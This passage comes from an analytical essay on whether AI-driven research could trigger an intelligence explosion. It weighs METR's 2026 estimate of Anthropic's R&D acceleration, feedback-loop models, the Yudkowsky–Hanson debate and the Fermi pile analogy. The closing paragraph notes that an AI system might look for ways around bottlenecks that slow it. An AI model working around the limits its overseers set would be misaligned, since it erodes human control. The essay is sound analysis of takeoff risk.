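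Staff surveys have similar problems. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, its framing, and the difficulty people have in judging such effects accurately.

### An outside measurement

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the first detailed outside estimate. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks, but used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, and says that the redacted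 details could help others go faster.

METR's main finding is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the underlying scores, on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

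METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's reservations: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

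Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. Users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in informal polls, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. Taken at face value, the doubling would meet the 15 per cent threshold if fewer than five index points separated the two models.

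The loop can double the pace of progress while still below the threshold. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, where x is the strength of the loop and outside inputs grow steadily, an improvement of 1 per cent from outside leads to a further x per cent through the loop, then x² per cent, and so on. If x is below 1, these add up to 1/(1 − x) per cent, so once growth settles down, capability rises 1/(1 − x) times as fast as it would without the loop. A loop of strength one half therefore doubles the growth rate, which then stays at that level. The same formula allows the different estimates to be compared on one scale.

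| Estimate | Loop strength x | Eventual speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Naam: 5 to 10 times too weak | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues, with productivity up 1.4 to 2 times | 0.14 to 0.28 | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues, with productivity up 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| METR, if AI caused all of the acceleration | 0.23 to 0.67 | 1.3 to 3 times |

METR's central estimate fits the more generous calibration and is hard to reconcile with Naam's, although the lowest results from its alternative methods would be consistent with his. The last row could understate the strength of the loop, because growth takes time to settle and had been speeding up for only a year. Small changes in strength also have an increasingly large effect above about 0.5. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the eventual speed-up from 2 to 4 times, and at 1 growth never settles at a steady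 pace.

AI's share of the acceleration is in dispute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 per cent. After allowing for the extra computing power, he puts AI's share below half rather than at 80 per cent.

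If he is right, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of less than 1.5, and the software loop's strength is below about one third. The extra chips still count towards the loops that run through money, since better models help pay for them. But acceleration from extra chips can last only as long as Anthropic can keep buying computing power faster than before.

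## How much weight can an argument carry that depends on a theory not yet written?

Under the more generous 2026 calibration, the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would have to become nearly twice as strong before progress accelerated on its own. Whether that will happen depends on how much systems more capable than today's would help research, which nobody can measure yet. Until someone can, only a theory of how capability produces more capability could answer the question, and people on both sides have drawn firm conclusions without one.

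### A programme for the missing theory

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that an explosion was likely, but he admitted that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents building still smarter ones. Earlier equations, such as Solomonoff's and Moravec's, dealt with more researchers or faster computers. Yudkowsky wanted to know the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses the ability it has to build larger, faster or better-designed minds.

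The possible answers differ widely. In one case, called the "intelligence fizzle", a system that puts in w units of work gains only the logarithm of w. With base-2 logarithms, 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 9.97, and reinvesting that gain raises the total to only 9.98. In the explosive case, each gain makes a larger one possible, and the system can reinvest it quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

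He proposed to work towards a theory in three steps:

1. Write each position in the debate as explicit growth curves, and state which historical observations would refute them.
2. Combine the positions in one model, so that readers can see which assumptions lead to which outcomes.
3. Start from a very wide range of possible curves, give simple ones more weight, mark down those that fit history badly, and calculate what the rest imply.

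Even from the third step he hoped for only a few crude yes-or-no answers, and he thought that early attempts would probably return "Dunno".

Economic models of automated research have since completed much of the first step and part of the second. Their assumptions are explicit, and data could refute them. But as Ord points out, the models do not yet describe how intelligence itself would grow. Ho and Whitfill's intervals for the returns to research together run from 0.38 to 3.21, a range so wide that it is also close to "Dunno".

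### What evolution and chess can show

In the meantime, Yudkowsky relied on history, especially human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the one before, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not take ten times as long. Human intelligence also required a brain only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times.

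His most careful argument is about energy. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, freeing energy for the rest of the body. But the brains of human ancestors grew, so better "software" must have increased the benefit of additional brain tissue. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may light so many more rooms that they spend more on lighting.

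This is fair evidence that returns had not collapsed by the time evolution reached the human level. It is much weaker evidence about returns beyond that level, and Yudkowsky lists several complications. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, so steps of similar length may have taken increasing effort. Planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers to record the failure. What was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, or the reverse.

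He "folds in" the curve to get from evolution to an explosion. Natural selection improved brains without any help from the brains themselves. A system that supplied the effort to improve itself would climb the same curve faster as its ability grew. He reads the evolutionary record as showing that intelligence rose in proportion to the total effort of selection, or somewhat faster.

Those two readings imply different kinds of growth. If ability rises in proportion to total effort, combining this with the curve gives a growth exponent of 1, which means exponential growth at an unknown pace. If ability rises as the square of the effort, the exponent is 1.5 and growth is singular. We can't tell from fossils which reading is right, because nobody has a unit for measuring how many times as intelligent *Homo sapiens* is as *Homo erectus*.

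Chess also gives mixed evidence. Each doubling of computing power adds only a roughly constant number of Elo points to an unchanged program, but better programs brought large gains. Yudkowsky gives Deep Blue about 2,700 points on 11.8 billion operations a second, and a later program, Deep Rybka 3, about 3,200 on 2.4 billion. That 500-point lead means odds of about 18 to 1 in the later program's favor, on a fifth of the computing power. The comparison overstates the gains from software, because the figure for Deep Blue leaves out its hundreds of purpose-built chess chips. Returns to hardware therefore diminished while returns to ideas remained high, but the ideas came from people.

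### Test near, apply far

The economist Robin Hanson had already objected to this way of arguing in a 2008 blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson's rule was to test near and apply far, meaning that a new concept should prove useful on familiar cases before it is applied to events nobody has seen. He wrote that "far is just the wrong place to try new things," because it is very easy to invent concepts for such events. A theory of how Einstein reached his great insights, for example, should also explain ordinary insights, because there are too few Einsteins to test it on.

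Hanson offered the familiar case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed a team that would build computer tools and repeatedly use them to build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community, as well as a few brilliant ones. He asked why a small team of AI minds should achieve runaway self-improvement when Engelbart's team did not.

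Yudkowsky attributed the difference partly to how quickly a group's output feeds back into its own work. That is reasonable, since people using Engelbart's tools still had to do all the thinking themselves. But it implies that a feedback loop between tools is not enough, and it leaves open how much of the thinking would have to be done by machines.

He also asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson granted that some hypothetical observers might have had too little evidence to do a decent job, so his rule may fail for the kind of event in dispute. But an untested concept would not necessarily have done better, since there were countless ones to choose from.

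Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as tested. Moore's law could describe progress over time, progress with rising investment, or progress from the work of engineers who think at a certain speed. All three readings fit the same data, because investment grew steadily over those years and the engineers were always human. They would make different predictions only if the engineers ran on the chips they design. Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's law would have kept the same pace if computers had been able to run human-level researchers from 1970 on. Hanson pointed to his growth model of an economy with machine workers. Yudkowsky replied that the model didn't address his question, because it took the pace of Moore's law as given and included no minds faster than human ones.

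In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky connected this with an argument in economics. For years, countries with higher inflation had seemed to have lower unemployment. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that such a pattern might not survive a change of policy, because employers and workers adjust to the new policy. A trend measured while people did the research may likewise break when machines take over. Yudkowsky's extreme case is a mind that runs a million times as fast as a human one and does a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange if such minds still needed the usual year and a half to design the next generation of chips.

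The same criticism applies to estimates of the returns to research, which are also based on human researchers. The criticism shows that we can't safely extrapolate the old trend, but it doesn't establish what trend would replace it.

Hanson's alternative was to compare the coming change with earlier changes of similar size. He counted four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred from their statistics that a new transition would leave the economy doubling every week to every month. Choosing the comparison is difficult because each choice looks natural to the person who makes it, and each gives a different answer. Kurzweil compared the future with Moore's law and expected the trend to continue. One participant in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. Yudkowsky was right that four cases can't support a forecast as narrow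 as Hanson's.

### How the forecasts have fared

We can now do some of the testing that Hanson asked for on both men's ideas. In 2008 Yudkowsky described an AI that does many tasks well but can't redesign itself, and that researchers improve fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this was possible but unlikely, and said it would count somewhat against his view. AI progress since then has looked a lot like what he described.

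In 2013 he expected any particular system either to stall without outside help or to enter a fast intelligence explosion, with perhaps only a narrow zone between the two. The evidence of 2026 puts AI in that zone, since it seems to speed up research noticeably while the self-improvement loop stays below the threshold for an explosion. But useful automated research is only a year or two old, so the zone may still prove narrow.

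One of his scenarios also had a self-improving AI learn to predict protein shapes and then use that ability to build molecular machines. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes in 2020 without improving itself, and no takeoff followed. Hanson's forecast of the route to advanced AI was no more accurate. He based his picture of the future on software copies of scanned human brains, and today's systems are not brain copies. Neither man's method has been accurate enough to justify much confidence in its longer-range forecasts.

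### Faith and the burden of proof

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) argue that belief in an intelligence explosion, or singularity, has no rational basis. They classify beliefs in important but unseen things by what supports them, and find neither rationalist nor empiricist evidence for the singularity (roughly, no support from reasoning or observation). They conclude that believers are fideists, people who believe on faith. They add that even in religion, thinkers such as Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz regarded fideism as little more than wishful thinking.

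The charge has some force against Good's word "unquestionably", but much less against someone who gives an explosion a probability of, say, 20 per cent and changes the figure as measurements come in. The evidence from fossils and chess is indirect but still counts. The charge has also weakened since 2011, because there are now estimates of the returns to research, some above the threshold.

Thorstad's more careful objection is that defenders of an intelligence explosion posit extraordinary growth and therefore need extraordinary evidence. He does not say that an explosion is physically impossible. By an extraordinary claim he means one with a low prior probability, that is, a low probability before anyone considers the arguments for it. As an example of a strong growth claim, he cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, has risen a thousandfold by 17.9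 months, and goes to infinity after 18 months.

Two people can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree because they started with different priors. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if an explosion is coming as it is otherwise. Someone who initially gave an explosion a 1 per cent chance should move to about 9 per cent, while someone who started at 20 per cent should move to about 71 per cent. Much of the disagreement between Thorstad and the people he criticises could therefore remain even if they agreed about every argument and measurement.

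The right prior depends on the claim. Thorstad disputes the claim that a sustained period of accelerating growth will leave machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and in control of human destiny. Chan and colleagues claim only that AI could compress years of progress into months. Their claim doesn't require growth over many orders of magnitude, so a fair prior for it should be much higher, and Thorstad's argument is weaker against it.

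Thorstad's detailed criticism of Bostrom is the strongest part of his case. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, Bostrom assumes that systems' intelligence has doubled every 18 months and infers that improvement gets easier as they become more powerful. Thorstad answers that hardware has improved exponentially while the resulting gains in intelligence have diminished. He also considers the claim that AI has become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, the result of doubling every two years, and asks what kind of intelligence could make that true and still support the conclusion. An argument that uses transistor counts to measure intelligence assumes a theory of how the two are related, when it needed to provide one.

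Falling research productivity, Thorstad's main positive evidence, is less decisive. He also cites farming, where between 1971 and 1991 rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields dropped by 15 per cent. This is a good reason to doubt that progress speeds up by itself while people do the research. But in the Jones model, a machine workforce can overcome falling research productivity if it grows fast enough.

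### Plausible without a law

Chalmers does not claim a law of intelligence either, and defends the key premise of his induction only as plausible. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) and his co-author, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, offer another defence by considering possible obstacles one by one. They start at the moment when a machine able to understand its own design "turns up for work" at an AI laboratory, then consider seven possible bottlenecks listed by the futurist Anders Sandberg, such as investment, slow experiments and hardware.

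Loosemore and Goertzel expect governments and companies to invest heavily in any machine that comes near the human level, whatever the state of the economy. Companies have since spent enormous sums on AI. Loosemore and Goertzel are less sure about experiments. Some may depend on physical processes that greater intelligence can't speed up, but a clever experimenter might replace a slow experiment with several quick ones, and nobody can know in advance how often that would work.

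Answering objections one at a time can make a conclusion look safer than it is. If seven independent bottlenecks each have a 90 per cent chance of being harmless, the chance that all seven are harmless is only 48 per cent. The bottlenecks are probably not independent, since a machine clever enough to overcome one might overcome others, so the figure could be higher. The authors accept an "irreducible uncertainty" and warn against firm conclusions, which is in tension with their title.

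Their definition of an explosion also doesn't require much speed. They mean a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level, even if it takes a century. A thousandfold rise in a century is growth of about 7 per cent a year. Their argument may well be right about where machines end up without supporting a fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky used a similar argument to estimate where an explosion would start. He considered an AI with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann that had explored computer science in greater depth and breadth than people ever have. If that system could not build something better than itself, then people could not either. So if an explosion can happen at all, it should begin at or below this level. The reasoning is persuasive, but it does not establish that an explosion can happen or how fast it would be.

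### Does ignorance favour a slow takeoff?

Gradual change is not the default just because nobody has proved otherwise. Yudkowsky points out that every argument for an explosion becomes, when negated, an argument against one, so doubts about one side also apply to the other. If we don't know how the returns to intelligence behave, we also don't know whether they diminish quickly.

If we know only that machine intelligence will take between a day and a century to go from human level to far beyond it, the chance that this takes less than a year depends on how we spread probability over that range. If every year is equally likely, the chance is about 1 per cent. If every tenfold range is equally likely, so that one to ten days is as probable as one to ten years, the chance is 56 per cent. Both assumptions are reasonable ways to express ignorance, but neither follows from any fact about AI.

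Yudkowsky sometimes suggests that our ignorance is a reason to expect an extreme outcome. In 2008 he mocked the idea that diminishing returns would have exactly the strength needed to produce a gentle takeoff. This would be a good point if growth depended on one fixed number that could take any value, but investment and other inputs respond to the rate of progress and can smooth it out. The world economy grew roughly exponentially through the arrival of electricity and computers without anyone tuning it to do so.

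He also argues that surprises should favour faster growth, because an intelligent system looks for the useful ones, such as an unknown shortcut, and ignores the rest, such as a bad investment it never makes. He worries about this argument because no observation could refute it. The argument also overlooks surprises that no system can ignore, such as an unexpected shortage of data or a kind of experiment that can't go any faster.

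### Preparing without a theory

High stakes can justify preparing for an unlikely event. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and has a one-in-five chance of preventing a loss of 1,000 units. If the probability of the loss is 1 per cent, the precaution is worth 2 units on average, twice its cost. If the probability is 0.1 per cent, it is worth only 0.2 units. Large stakes lower the probability at which it makes sense to act, but they are not evidence that the event will happen, and the calculation still requires a rough estimate of how likely it is.

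An argument for precaution also needs a reason to think the precaution would work. Yudkowsky recommends preparing for several possible outcomes when the theory can't distinguish between them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says it is better to wait until most problems appear in substantial form, because saving resources now leaves more to use later. He makes exceptions where early action has unusual leverage, and thinks the main question in the debate is whether AI is one of them.

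Waiting is sensible if the takeoff lasts for decades, but if it lasts for months, there may be no time to build an institution or train researchers once the problem is visible. Hanson's advice to wait therefore assumes that the takeoff will be slow, which is part of what is in dispute. The advice to start now also assumes part of the answer, because early work may address a kind of AI that never arrives, as work on scanned brains would have done.

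### Sceptics who need a theory too

The claim that an intelligence explosion can't happen is as strong as Good's. Bringsjord accused believers of holding their view on faith, but he called the scenario mathematically impossible. His proof works only if superintelligence requires a machine that can compute what no ordinary computer can, and nobody has a theory of intelligence that implies this.

Yudkowsky traces the mistake to definitions. One of his examples is Mahoney's limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of closed programs, which is relevant only if a machine has to gain complexity before it can do anything impressive. He compares this to early scientists asking why fire is hot. If they had first defined fire as the release of phlogiston, which does not exist, they would have built a false answer into the question.

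Another sceptical claim is that AI will reach the human level and stop there. A theory that implied this would have to explain why the difficulty rises sharply at that point. The claim that linear gains always need exponentially more computing would have to explain how human brains can do so much more than chimpanzee brains when they are only four times the size.

Thorstad mostly avoids such claims, since he needs to show only that the other side has not made its case. But he also writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be "uncontroversial", which is much stronger than saying its defenders have failed to support it. This stronger claim follows only for someone who shares his low prior.

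### The pile under the rackets court

Physicists understood how a nuclear chain reaction could run away before they started one. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues used a pile of uranium and graphite bricks to produce the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Yudkowsky uses this case to illustrate what a theory of the intelligence explosion might provide, though he denies that he means it as an argument by analogy.

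When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. In the theory, whether this reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. The reaction grows exponentially if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1, unless neutrons arrive from outside. Fermi used measurements of uranium and graphite to calculate that the pile would pass the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers.

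Fermi's team added the 57th layer with neutron-absorbing cadmium rods in place, then pulled one rod out in steps. After each step, the neutron level rose and then settled at 1/(1 − k) times the level that outside neutrons alone would have produced, which is 10 times when k is 0.9 and 100 times when k is 0.99. The speed-up from an AI loop below its threshold follows the same formula. Fermi then predicted that one more pull would make the reaction sustain itself. After that pull, the neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until the team shut the reaction down.

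The pile had a k of only 1.0006. It was controllable because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. Had k been 1.0006 with the immediate neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second and risen a thousandfold in one second. The loop is equally strong in both cases, but the average generation time differs by a factor of about 1,200. No one could have seen this difference in a graph of the neutron level up to that afternoon.

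Like Fermi's theory, the models of Cunningham and colleagues supply a condition and identify the numbers to measure, but the comparison fails in several ways.

- **The threshold means something different.** At k = 1 the pile goes from dying away to exponential growth. In the AI models the threshold separates growth that slows from growth that speeds up, so the counterpart of the neutron level is the growth rate of AI ability.
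- **Neutrons are all alike.** The fourteenth doubling in Chicago worked exactly like the first. A better AI system may be good at different parts of research from its predecessor, and the remaining problems will also be different, so the strength of the loop changes as it runs.
- **Physicists could measure the parts separately.** They tested small amounts of uranium and graphite before they built the pile. Nobody can test in advance how much research gains from a system that does not exist yet.

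Outside inputs are also much harder to separate from the feedback loop in AI than in Fermi's reactor. Fermi's team could count neutrons and control the rods, while METR and its critics still disagree about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI and how much from additional chips. Yudkowsky also notes that uranium does not push a cadmium rod back out. An AI system, or the company that runs it, can look for ways around whatever is slowing it down, so a bottleneck measured today, such as the number of experiments a chip can run, may change.
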